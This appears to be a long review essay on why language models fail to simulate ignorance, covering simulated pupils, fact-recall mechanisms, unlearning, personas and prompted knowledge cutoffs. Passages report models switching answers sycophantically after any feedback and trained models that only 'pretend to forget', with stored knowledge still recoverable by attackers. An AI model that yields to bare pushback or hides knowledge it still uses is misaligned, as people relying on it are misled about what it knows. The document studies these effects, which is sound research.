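After a pupil answers, a teacher asks for reasons, offers hints and tries another example, whereas a test question ends with the answer. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* analyses 130 transcripts of teachers practising on three simulated pupils: a first-grader who adds by drawing circles and counting, a fifth-grader who identifies a mystery powder, and Raphael. The transcripts contain 3,339 replies from the pupils. The researchers chose transcripts in which human annotators had found at least one reply that broke the pupil's profile, so the figures don't show how often such violations happen in general.

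In subtraction, 66.9% of the violations involved too much knowledge, as when Raphael correctly takes 30 from 325. Another 12.4% involved too much self-awareness, meaning that the pupil recognised a misconception or learned something the profile ruled out. The corresponding figures were 55.4% and 10.7% for the powder scenario, and 36.5% and 7.7% for addition. The remaining violations included pupils who lacked an ability they should have had, so excess ability accounted for most violations in only two of the three scenarios. The researchers also warn against concluding that self-awareness is easier to control, because they didn't check how often the teachers' questions called for it.

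The two kinds of error may have different sources. A correct subtraction has to come from what the model learned in training, but a simulated pupil's knowledge of his own misconception can come from the prompt, because the designer has to describe the misconception there. In one exchange, the teacher offers Raphael a hint, and he replies that he probably went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. This is almost exactly how his profile describes the misconception.

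The researchers next took earlier cases in which GPT-5.3-chat, playing one of two pupils, had shown more ability in subtraction or science than the pupil's profile allowed. They put the same teacher's question to several models, three times for each case. The table shows how often the new replies also violated the profile.

| | Subtraction | Mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| Question on its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
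| Earlier conversation included in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Earlier conversation replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation regenerated with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The model had already failed each of these questions once, so the high rates don't show how it usually behaves. Comparing the rows is more useful, although the percentages could come from as few as 20 subtraction cases. Four language models judged the replies, and they could see the original violation. When people reviewed about 200 of the replies on which at least three judges agreed, they reached the same verdict 81% of the time. With that much noise, the difference between 61.7% and 70.0% may mean little, but the jump to around 90% is harder to attribute to noise.

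The researchers suggest that the model faces competing demands in a conversation, where it has to keep the misconception and also respond helpfully to the teacher. The recorded conversations themselves could also contribute. If they contain earlier slips by the simulated pupil, a model that continues them will tend to stay consistent with a pupil who already seems to know too much. This would fit the lower rates when the model wrote the pupil's earlier replies itself. In either case, a designer who tests a simulated pupil only with isolated questions will probably overestimate how well it stays in character.

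### Feedback that should change nothing

Raphael's profile forbids him to learn, which suits an exercise in finding out how a pupil thinks. A simulated pupil for practice in teaching should change its mind when an explanation addresses its misconception and otherwise stay wrong or confused. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether models do this.

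Suppose a pupil with Raphael's misconception has answered 63 to 182 − 125. A teacher who explains borrowing has addressed the misconception, and the pupil might well arrive at 57. If the teacher explains some other common error, or says only that the answer is wrong, the pupil has no new reason to borrow. A believable reply might be to ask why the method doesn't work. Do and colleagues generated all three kinds of feedback for each problem and measured how often the simulated pupil switched to the correct answer. Their score is

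*S* = *F*ₜ − ½(*F*ₘ + *F*₉)

where *F*ₜ is the switching rate after feedback on the right misconception, *F*ₘ after feedback on a different one, and *F*₉ after a bare statement that the answer is wrong. A pupil who switched only when the feedback was relevant would score 1, and one who switched equally often in every case would score 0.

Do and colleagues ran the test on seven open-weight models, using two sets of mathematics problems and two prompts, one of which encouraged the model to consider whether the feedback applied to its reasoning. For Llama 3.3 70B, on one set of problems, the three rates were 0.91, 0.89 and 0.73, so the score was 0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.10. The highest score for any model was 0.14, and five of the seven never scored above 0.02. When told only that they were wrong, those five gave the correct answer at least 92% of the time. The study didn't test real pupils,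 but it seems very unlikely that nearly all pupils with a misconception would get the right answer after hearing "try again".

They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to simulating students by prompting. That goes too far, because their prompts gave the model the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. Without a specific misconception to follow, the model could easily respond by solving the problem afresh.

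In a further experiment that partly answers this objection, Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer before they received any feedback. Several of the stronger models gave a coherent explanation that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it as readily as before. So a model can describe a mistaken way of thinking without following it in the next reply. The experiment did not test the most favourable case, in which the prompt states the misconception and tells the model exactly when to give it up. The simulated pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* were given explicit misconceptions, but the researchers chose transcripts in which something had gone wrong. Neither study shows how often a carefully specified pupil stays in character.

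Training made a large difference. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several thousand examples of pupils who changed their answer only after relevant feedback. On one set of problems, the score rose by 0.555 for Qwen3 4B and 0.447 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other, which divides misconceptions more finely, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, found that training on artificial examples of faulty reasoning made a model better at producing the wrong answer that a given misconception implies. These results count against the strongest form of the competence paradox, because a model that has learned a correct method can apparently learn to withhold it selectively, even if the prompts in these studies didn't make it do so.

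It is difficult to confine a simulated pupil's mistake to the right problems. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on a single misconception start to apply it where it doesn't belong, and get problems wrong that the pupil should be able to solve. Mixing in correct solutions prevented this, and a share of 25% was enough. A prompt that describes only what a pupil gets wrong may also need examples of what the pupil gets right.

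## Why stored knowledge is hard to switch off from the prompt

To play Raphael, a model has to use a whole procedure in some answers and keep it out of others. Recalling a single fact is simpler, and researchers have traced step by step how models with public weights do it. Their work suggests where an instruction to act ignorant could interfere with recall, and why it might only partly work.

### How a model recalls a fact

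Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers, its "state", for each one. It then updates these states in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, through a set of attention heads that work in parallel and can each pick up something different. A small network called an MLP then processes each token's state separately. Both add their results to what is already there:

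new state = old state + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that matter when a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the landmark's name, which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. If this made "Seattle" likely again, the restored state must have carried information about the answer.

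Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The MLPs therefore seemed to supply the fact while the model was processing the name, well before it had to answer.

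In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen tokens in two models to trace how the models recall facts. Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". In the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the state at the last token of its name. Attention then passes information about the relation, ownership, to the final token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads use this information to extract the matching attribute, Apple, from the company's name. Blocking the final token's attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

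The model gathers far more attributes at the name than the question needs. When Geva and colleagues translated the state at "Iron Man" directly into words, the top candidates included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In "Beats Music is owned by", the model can't be selective at the name, because tokens only receive information from earlier tokens and "owned" comes after it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes this kind of retrieval as automatic. In its idealised example, the weights add the facts linked to Michael Jordan whenever the internal feature for him becomes active.

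Work on newer models complicates this account. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts each on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they searched for a small set of layers that could produce the right answer while the other layers processed a different name, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not consecutive. On average, the original name needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

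In 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen, Hochman and colleagues also found a different set of layers, usually deeper, that could produce the same fact. If models normally use these backup routes, an instruction that weakened one route might leave another intact. But they note that the backups could equally be unused remnants of training. Models also differ in which components store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models based on Qwen store facts more in attention than in MLPs, unlike GPT-based models.

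### Where an instruction can act

An instruction leaves all the stored associations in place and can affect only the tokens that come after it, so its position matters. If it comes before the question, it can affect how the model processes the name in the question. If it comes after, the model has already computed its states at the name without it. This may be why Ding and colleagues found that a date instruction works better before the question, although they measured only the models' answers.

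An instruction placed before a question could weaken the retrieval of a fact, or it could leave retrieval alone and change how the model later selects an answer. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, provide evidence that text in the prompt can weaken retrieval. They gave models that process both text and images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They used only subjects that the model could recognise and facts that it could recall.

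Gemma 3 12B gave the country stored in its weights only 2.2% of the time when the question named a building, and otherwise mostly followed the false statement. It gave the stored country 83.0% of the time when the question showed a picture instead. This difference varied a great deal between models. Ministral 3 8B gave the stored country 88.8% of the time even when the question named the building, while Gemma 3 27B rarely gave it with either a name or a picture.

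To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues blocked the name's tokens from receiving information from the false statement, and the model's preference moved sharply towards the stored answer. When they repeated this with the MLPs' contributions at the name fixed to their values from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. So the false statement had worked largely by damping the MLPs' retrieval of the stored fact. With a picture, the model needs several layers to recognise the building, which is too late for the damping to have much effect.

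This counts against the strongest form of the surface view, in which a prompt changes only the output. But the instruction "Assume you know nothing after 2018" differs from a false statement about a building, because it doesn't name the subject or supply another answer. The picture result also suggests a speculative reason why indirect questions might be harder. The model may have to process the words "Tokyo Olympics" for several layers before it connects them with an event the prompt rules out, and by then the later date may already be part of its internal state.

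Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, studied how stored facts compete with supplied ones in 31 models, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They used the logit lens, which converts the state at each layer into words as though it were the last layer. The preference for Warsaw or London became clear only in the second half of the network. This is compatible with early damping, because they read the state at the final token, whereas Paraselli and colleagues intervened at the name.

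Whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge can also depend heavily on wording. After the same false statement, Qwen3 14B never gave the stored capital in the question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

### How an answer can change while the knowledge keeps its influence

Recall seems to work partly by addition. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises research in which several mechanisms each add something to the final answer. An instruction that contributes to the same sum can outweigh stored knowledge without cancelling it. Paraselli and colleagues measure the balance with a margin:

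*M* = log P(stored answer) − log P(answer from the prompt)

The same measure applies to the Tokyo question, where 2021 is the stored answer and 2020 is the answer that fits the cutoff. Suppose that, without an instruction, a model answers 2021 in 98% of draws and 2020 in the other 2%. The margin is then ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) = 3.9. In the earlier invented example, the instructed model answered 2021 in 30% of draws, a margin of ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.8, while the truly ignorant model answered 2021 in only 2%, a margin of −3.9.

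The instruction has reversed the model's usual answer, but it has moved the margin by only 4.7 of the 7.8 needed for equivalence, or about 61%. A test that checks only the most likely answer would count this as a success. A probability forecast or a rating has no such threshold, so the remaining stored knowledge can still change the number.

The Tokyo question also differs from the false capitals because both answers are in the weights. Articles from before the postponement gave 2020, and later ones gave 2021. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between two stored facts in four models and traced them to the final few layers, where a small share of the attention heads could change the result. Its tentative explanation is that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and the prompt determines which circuit produces the stronger signal. If so, a prompted cutoff has to strengthen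 the signal for the older fact, which may be easier than suppressing a fact with no stored alternative.

A date in the prompt somewhat influences what a model retrieves. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that seem to specialise in dated facts, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004. They disabled these heads in three small models and measured the average probability of the correct answer.

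| | Dated facts, heads working | Dated facts, heads disabled | Timeless facts, heads working | Timeless facts, heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7% | 25.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4% | 19.8% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% | 26.0% | 59.8% | 60.6% |

With the heads disabled, Llama 2 often preferred a president from a different year. The heads also responded to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't depend on seeing a number. However, the models kept most of their modest ability to recall dated facts when the heads were disabled. Recalling a dated fact is also easier than pretending not to know later ones. A model can say who was president in 2004 by finding the fact that matches the date, but to answer as if it were 2004, it also has to exclude everything people learned afterward, including about 2004 itself.

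### What could make a fact hard to ignore

Repetition in the training data is the best-supported proposed cause. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of scholarly references improves with model size and the amount of training text on the topic. These two factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models. The improvement follows an S-shaped curve, so extra text helps little when a topic is almost absent from the data or when recall is already near its maximum.

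Repetition also seems to make a fact harder to override. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases in which a model's stored answer had already come up, for instance because the model had stated it before seeing a conflicting source. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds that the model would follow the source by 31% to 40%. If the model had been following the source half the time, that rise would reduce the rate to about 38% to 41%.

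Fouilhé and colleagues used how common a country's name is as a rough measure of repetition, and found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of their 31 models. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. One explanation they offer is that these models have seen so much text that they firmly store even countries that are rarely mentioned.

All of this evidence concerns supplied facts, and popular facts differ from obscure ones in more than repetition. The evidence fits Li and colleagues' suspicion that politics leaked more than business in their forecasts because it was heavily covered. But leakage doesn't require heavy repetition, since the personas in Lee and colleagues' study leaned towards real items as obscure as psyllium husk.

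Another proposed cause is that the fact to be ignored can be inferred from many others. Someone who forgot that the Tokyo Games took place in 2021 could still work it out from a medal winner's age or a photograph of an empty stadium. Most of the evidence for this comes from unlearning, where researchers change the model's weights. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but could infer it from knowing that they have the same parents.

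The researchers chose 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels for each of two models and mapped the chains of other facts that supported them. They found about 28 chains per fact for Gemma 4 31B and 32 for Qwen3.5 27B, but they had deliberately picked facts with many chains. They then trained the models to forget either the chosen facts alone or the supporting facts as well.

With one training method, making Gemma forget the supporting facts raised its score for broken chains from 0.387 to 0.999, where 1 is the maximum. But the share of nearby facts on which it gave the same answer as before fell from 92.6% to 19.6%. Removing only a selected set of supporting facts gave a score of 0.583 and left 84.4% of the nearby answers unchanged. The score measures how much the supporting facts weakened, so training a model to forget them raises it almost automatically. The loss of nearby knowledge is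 more informative because it shows how hard it can be to remove a fact without affecting related ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that models they had not yet altered can activate related knowledge without stating it. They asked about a character, translated the model's intermediate states into words, and found related names that the reply didn't mention. Searching from these names as well as the ones in the replies increased the number of valid chains by 66% for Gemma and 18% for Qwen. These findings make the explanation plausible for prompted ignorance but don't test it. The somewhat lower scores on indirect questions also fit the explanation.

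The evidence that undated training text causes the problem is weak. The idea is reasonable because much writing doesn't say when it was written. A model that learned a fact from such text may not reliably link it to a date, and so couldn't reliably tell whether a cutoff instruction excludes it. The vague memory of release dates that Crane and colleagues found in Claude fits this explanation. *Temporal Attention for Language Models* (2022) proposes giving the model the date of each text as a separate input, and mentions earlier systems that put a date marker before each sentence. These proposals show how developers could supply dates, but the relevant test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with dates and one without, and compare how well they keep to a prompted cutoff. The heads that Park and colleagues found show that ordinary training already teaches a model some connections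 between facts and dates.

### Naming the thing to be ignored

People told not to think of a white bear often think of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested for something similar with prompts alone. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe an Arctic environment, and either said nothing about white bears, told it to include one, or told it not to mention one. They used 17 concepts in all, including knives and passwords.

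They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each concept in the model's internal states and score it from 0 to 1. At the final token, the largest difference was in layer 3, where the average score was 0.39 when the prompt didn't raise the concept and 0.67 when it forbade the concept. The difference shrank in deeper layers. Averaging over all tokens gave a much larger difference, with scores of 0.16 and 0.79 in layer 1. But that average appears to include the words "white bear" in the prompt itself, which would be expected to produce a high score.

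Ramnauth and Scassellati partly addressed this problem by replacing the name with a description, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The probes still detected the concept easily, in this model and two others. However, the description specifies the same animal, and a model has to process it to follow the instruction. Probe scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, lower when it forbade the concept, and lowest when it left the concept out. The models therefore didn't show the full white bear effect, in which forbidding a thought makes it stronger than inviting it.

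The effect on the answers was small. The forbidden words never appeared, but they appeared in 10.0% of answers to prompts that didn't raise the concept. Forbidding a concept brought the text slightly closer to it in meaning, by 0.012 on a similarity measure (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). These results are correlations, so they don't establish that the internal trace caused this shift in meaning.

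Naming something can backfire more obviously in a very small model. Fouilhé and colleagues changed their false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London". The change had little effect on how often the smallest Pythia model they tested, with 160 million weights, preferred London to Warsaw, but it lowered the rate by 42 percentage points in the largest, with 12 billion. Larger models were evidently better at using the word "not", at least in this family.

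Naming the forbidden knowledge in the prompt is unlikely to be the main cause of leakage. "Assume you know nothing after 2018" doesn't name the pandemic, but models given such instructions still leak. Telling a model that its persona has never heard of psyllium husk does name it, but any question about how the persona would rate it would name it anyway. Avoiding a word also differs from lacking a fact. A person who agrees not to mention white bears still knows about them, so a trace of a bear in the model's internal states doesn't violate the same request.

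### Training a model to answer "forgot"

Another possible cause is that pretraining text probably has few examples of someone reading an instruction to ignore a fact and then answering exactly as if they had never learned it. The main evidence is indirect and comes from studies that gave models this kind of practice. Do and colleagues used simulated pupils, and Takashiro and colleagues used the marker for forbidden words described earlier.

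Takashiro and colleagues trained models on pairs of a marked word *u* and a question *q*. If the question concerned the marked word, the target was "forgot". Otherwise it was the normal answer *r*. The training minimised the sum of two losses:

*L* = −Σ log P("forgot" | *u*, *q*) − Σ log P(*r* | *u*, *q*)

The first sum covers questions such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" when the marked word is "Paris". The second covers the same question when the marked word is "Japan", so the model can't succeed by always answering "forgot". Training took about ten minutes per model on a handful of powerful chips.

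The table gives results for two models. "Forgot" is the percentage of questions about the marked word to which the model answered "forgot", and "Answered" is the percentage of other questions that it answered correctly. Questions on familiar topics were about real authors, like those in training, and questions on new topics were about general world facts.

| | Familiar: Forgot | Familiar: Answered | New: Forgot | New: Answered |
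|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, instruction only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B, with five examples | 90.0 | 25.0 | 95.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, with five examples | 35.0 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 90.0 | 75.0 | 46.2 | 74.4 |

Takashiro and colleagues conclude from the zeros that a plain instruction doesn't give models this ability, but the zeros probably reflect the format of the answers. These models can certainly answer some questions about well-known authors and places, yet every score in the "Answered" columns is exactly zero. The instruction told the model that it would forget anything after the marker and be unable to answer questions about it, but didn't ask for the word "forgot", the only response that counted. It also told the model to act normally if there was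 no marker, even though the questions it was supposed to answer normally did contain one.

Five examples in the prompt, with no training, made Llama 2 answer "forgot" most of the time. It gave that answer far too often, which suggests that it had copied the response without learning when to use it. Training made the model more selective, so practice helps. But brief fine-tuning can teach a model many new habits, and answering with a fixed word is not the same as simulating ignorance. Lack of practice is therefore a credible cause of leakage, but there is no direct evidence that it is the main one.

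### What the layers show after that training

Takashiro and colleagues applied the logit lens to the trained models on the Eiffel Tower question, with "Paris" marked. They report that "Paris" appears in the middle layers and persists until the last layer, where the model switches to "forgot". They conclude that language models "pretend to forget".

However, "Paris" appears at a token inside the marker that closes the user's turn, while "forgot" appears at the marker's final token, where the model begins its reply. This shows that the model retrieved the answer while processing the prompt, but not that a single state carried "Paris" through every layer until "forgot" replaced it at the end.

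They also counted the layers in which the correct answer was the top candidate. By their formula, the score is the average number of such layers per question. After the main form of training, Llama 2 7B scored 0.03 on familiar questions about authors and 0.14 on new topics. Mistral 7B scored 0.02 and 0.26. If the formula is right, the lens did not show the answer as the top candidate in any layer for at least 97% of the familiar questions to Llama 2. The clear Eiffel Tower example therefore seems unusual, at least by this measure.

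A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. In one variant, Takashiro and colleagues trained only the last layer, which left the earlier layers and all their stored facts unchanged. The score was still zero or close to it in every test, which they describe as aggressive forgetting. The measure must have missed knowledge that was there, perhaps because the top candidate in a middle layer is often not a readable answer.

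Takashiro and colleagues produced the behaviour by changing the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are also both from 2023. Training that rewards the word "forgot" might well add a mechanism near the output that suppresses the answer, because that lowers the loss without disturbing anything else. A model that is only prompted has no such mechanism unless its earlier training happened to create one. Results from Paraselli and colleagues suggest that prompts can act earlier in the network, so late suppression in a fine-tuned model is weak evidence about a prompted one.

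### Detecting knowledge that a model doesn't state

Peleg and colleagues propose a way to detect stored knowledge without asking the model to produce it. They take a question about Harry Potter, for example, and a copy with the identifying names replaced. Subtracting the model's internal state for the copy from its state for the original leaves a vector *v* that should reflect what the names contribute:

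*v* = state for the original question − state for the anonymous copy

The vectors from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it has never encountered it. One of the measures divides the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction in each, and calculates one minus the mean squared cosine between these directions. The result is 0 when all the directions coincide and approaches 1 when they are unrelated.

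Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about fictitious authors, using ten models from three families. On this measure, the questions about fictitious authors produced more scatter in all ten models, by an average of 0.69. A comparison using Star Wars gave a similar result. The method doesn't need a separate search for the best layer in each model, because a layer about 80% of the way through the network was good enough.

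However, the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the other set concerns unrelated authors, and this variety may account for some of the scatter. Testing Star Wars against the same authors has the same problem. A better control would be a newly invented world with as many interconnected characters as Harry Potter's.

Peleg and colleagues then applied their measures to models after unlearning. In one case, Llama 3 8B no longer reproduced any of the correct answers, but two of the measures barely changed, which suggests that the training had mostly suppressed the output. Across 44 or 45 such runs, the knowledge was harder to recover by putting examples in the prompt when models had more scatter (correlation about −0.5). But on a related measure, more scatter went with easier recovery when an attacker directly altered the model's internal states (correlation 0.48). High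 scatter therefore doesn't simply mean that the knowledge is gone.

These tests compared known subjects with invented ones, and original models with fine-tuned ones, but none used a model told to act ignorant. Researchers could run the same measurement on one model with and without a prompted cutoff. If the pattern for a forbidden event began to resemble the pattern for an invented one, the instruction would be changing the model's internal processing as well as its output. If the pattern stayed the same, the model would still be representing the event internally, but this wouldn't show that the event had influenced a forecast. To show that, researchers would have to disrupt the pattern and check whether the forecast moved towards the one given by a model that had never learned of the event.

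## Whether instruction training, scale and reasoning help

Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and to give correct, helpful answers. These goals agree for most requests but can conflict when a prompt sets a knowledge cutoff. If a user sets a 2018 cutoff and asks for the year of the Tokyo Olympics, a model that follows the instruction should answer "2020", the scheduled year, even though the correct answer is "2021". More post-training could therefore make a model better or worse at pretending not to know something, and so could larger scale or reasoning before answering.

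### When training rewards correct answers

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, worked out how training that rewards only correct final answers changes the characters a model can play. They treat each response as a style plus a line of reasoning. Let *w*(*s*) be the probability that the model answers a prompt in style *s* before this training, and *μ*(*s*) the chance that an answer in that style is correct. After training, the probability of each style is proportional to

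*w*(*s*) × [1 + (*K* − 1) × *μ*(*s*)]

where *K* is larger the more strongly the training favours correct answers over staying close to the original model. A style that usually leads to wrong answers gains little from the second factor, so it loses ground to the others.

Suppose a prompt asks the model to answer as a struggling third-grader (the numbers here are invented). Before the training, the model answers in that pupil's style 80% of the time and gets 10% of those answers right. The other 20% of the time, it answers in a capable solver's style and gets 90% right, so its overall accuracy is 26%. With *K* = 20, the second factor is 2.9 for the pupil and 18.1 for the solver. The share of answers in the pupil's style falls to (0.8 × 2.9) ÷ (0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 18.1) = 39%. Correct answers also become more common within each style, and overall accuracy rises to about 88%.

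The calculation assumes that the persona was in the prompt during training and that staying in character was not rewarded. Training on mathematics problems usually involves no personas, so its effect on a persona introduced later is less certain. Rewarding the model for behaving like the described person would have the opposite effect from the one calculated.

Oh and colleagues trained copies of one model on school mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers slightly lowered the model's score on a role-play test, from 3.19 to 3.06. Training the model to imitate standard solutions lowered the score to 2.53. When they rewarded correct answers but put a randomly chosen persona in each prompt, the score rose to 3.41.

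This last result is less encouraging for simulated ignorance than it looks. On a harder set of problems, the lowest accuracy of any persona rose from 28.6% in the starting model to 34.0% after ordinary reward training and 41.0% after training with personas. Oh and colleagues wanted that increase, because they were trying to stop unsuitable personas from worsening a model's answers. But a researcher who needs a believable kindergartener would get a model that imitates the child's voice better but is also better at mathematics.

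### Pretrained models and assistants as simulated people

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compares seven pretrained models of 7 to 24 billion weights with their assistant versions. The models wrote a person's next message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats between people and AI models. One measure, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when a set of generated messages is hard to tell from a set of human ones. The pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections, and the assistants scored substantially lower.

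Assistants also assign much lower probabilities to what people write than to their own messages, while pretrained models assign about equal probabilities to both. Moon and colleagues report a similar pattern on Reddit text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was typically 50% to 100% higher for the assistant version of a model than for the pretrained version.

In a travel-planning task, assistants failed to hold back information they had been given. The simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating because of COVID-19, and the conversation opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real person and the pretrained model both replied that they were fine, but the assistant version immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Assistants expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with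 about one for people and pretrained models. Some of this difference arose because the assistants copied the list's wording, which made their preferences easier to detect.

However, none of these measurements tests whether a model can answer as if it lacked a fact. A traveller who doesn't mention a preference still knows about it, and a model could imitate Reddit users perfectly and still say that the Tokyo Games took place in 2021. Part of the difference between the pretrained models and the assistants may also come from the prompt, because the pretrained models received the conversation in its natural form, whereas the assistants received an instruction to simulate the user.

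The characters that assistants play badly may still be in the weights. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal states that correspond to traits such as being evil. Directions found early in pretraining could still bring out the trait in the finished assistant. Post-training weakened the traits mainly during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. If the same holds for ignorant characters, a stronger push might bring them out. But being evil is a character trait, and lacking a fact may not correspond to any such direction.

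### Turning up a system prompt

In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a different, stronger way to steer a model. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old is asked for the melting point of iron and answers 1,538 degrees Celsius. They suggest that the persona influences the model, but too weakly to overcome the habits of a helpful assistant.

Their method runs the model twice for each token, once with the persona in the system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible token a score, which the model would normally convert into a probability. The method combines the two sets of scores:

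new score = *z*ₚ + *α* × (*z*ₚ − *z*₀)

where *z*ₚ is the score with the persona, *z*₀ is the score with the default prompt, and *α* sets the strength. At *α* = 0 the persona prompt works as usual. At *α* = 1 its effect doubles.

In the invented Tokyo example from the previous section, the cutoff instruction moved the margin in favour of 2021 from 3.89 to −0.85, a shift of 4.74. Setting *α* to 1 would apply that shift again and give −5.59, or a 0.4% chance of answering 2021, which is lower than the 2% of a truly ignorant model. An *α* of 0.64 would give 2%, but a researcher would have to know how the ignorant model answers to find that value, and another question would need a different one.

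Dong and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems, with models playing weak and strong students. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Weak student, *α* = 0 | Weak student, *α* = 2 | Strong student, *α* = 0 | Strong student, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.0 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 83.0 |
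| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 19.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 81.5 |

The drop for the Qwen models is large. But Olmo's weak student got only 19% right with the ordinary prompt, so not all assistants resist such a persona. The strong students also lost between 7.5 and 18 points, which suggests that some of the weak students' decline reflects a general loss of accuracy. Dong and colleagues didn't compare the results with those of real students, so we don't know whether 11% is realistic or whether a weak student would make the same mistakes.

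The method can also be unselective in other tasks. When Llama played a specialist that should decline questions outside its field, such as a medical assistant, raising *α* from 0 to 2 increased its refusals of those questions from 17.9% to 80.7% but cut its acceptance of suitable questions from 98.9% to 43.9%. Replacing the default prompt with a description of an overly helpful assistant that answers everything gave a better balance, with Llama refusing 55.3% of outside questions and accepting 97.1% of suitable ones. For a prompted cutoff, the equivalent of that description might be a prompt that encourages hindsight.

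Dong and colleagues attribute the weak effect of ordinary personas to post-training. In support, they found that requests that go against an assistant's usual behaviour needed a higher *α* than requests about format. But they tested only assistants, and the formula would amplify a weak prompt regardless of why it was weak. A pretrained model might need just as much amplification to play a six-year-old.

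### Knowledge lost by accident

Instruction training can also give a prompt more influence over what a model recalls. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested this with personas that should help, such as an expert in mathematics or the humanities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

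In one example, the question was how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, the model correctly noted that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. With the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3.

The losses on MMLU were larger in models tuned more heavily to follow system prompts. The same models benefited more when the persona called for caution. In one test, a safety monitor persona raised refusals of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues offer as a possible explanation that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. The models also came from different developers and differed in more than their system-prompt tuning.

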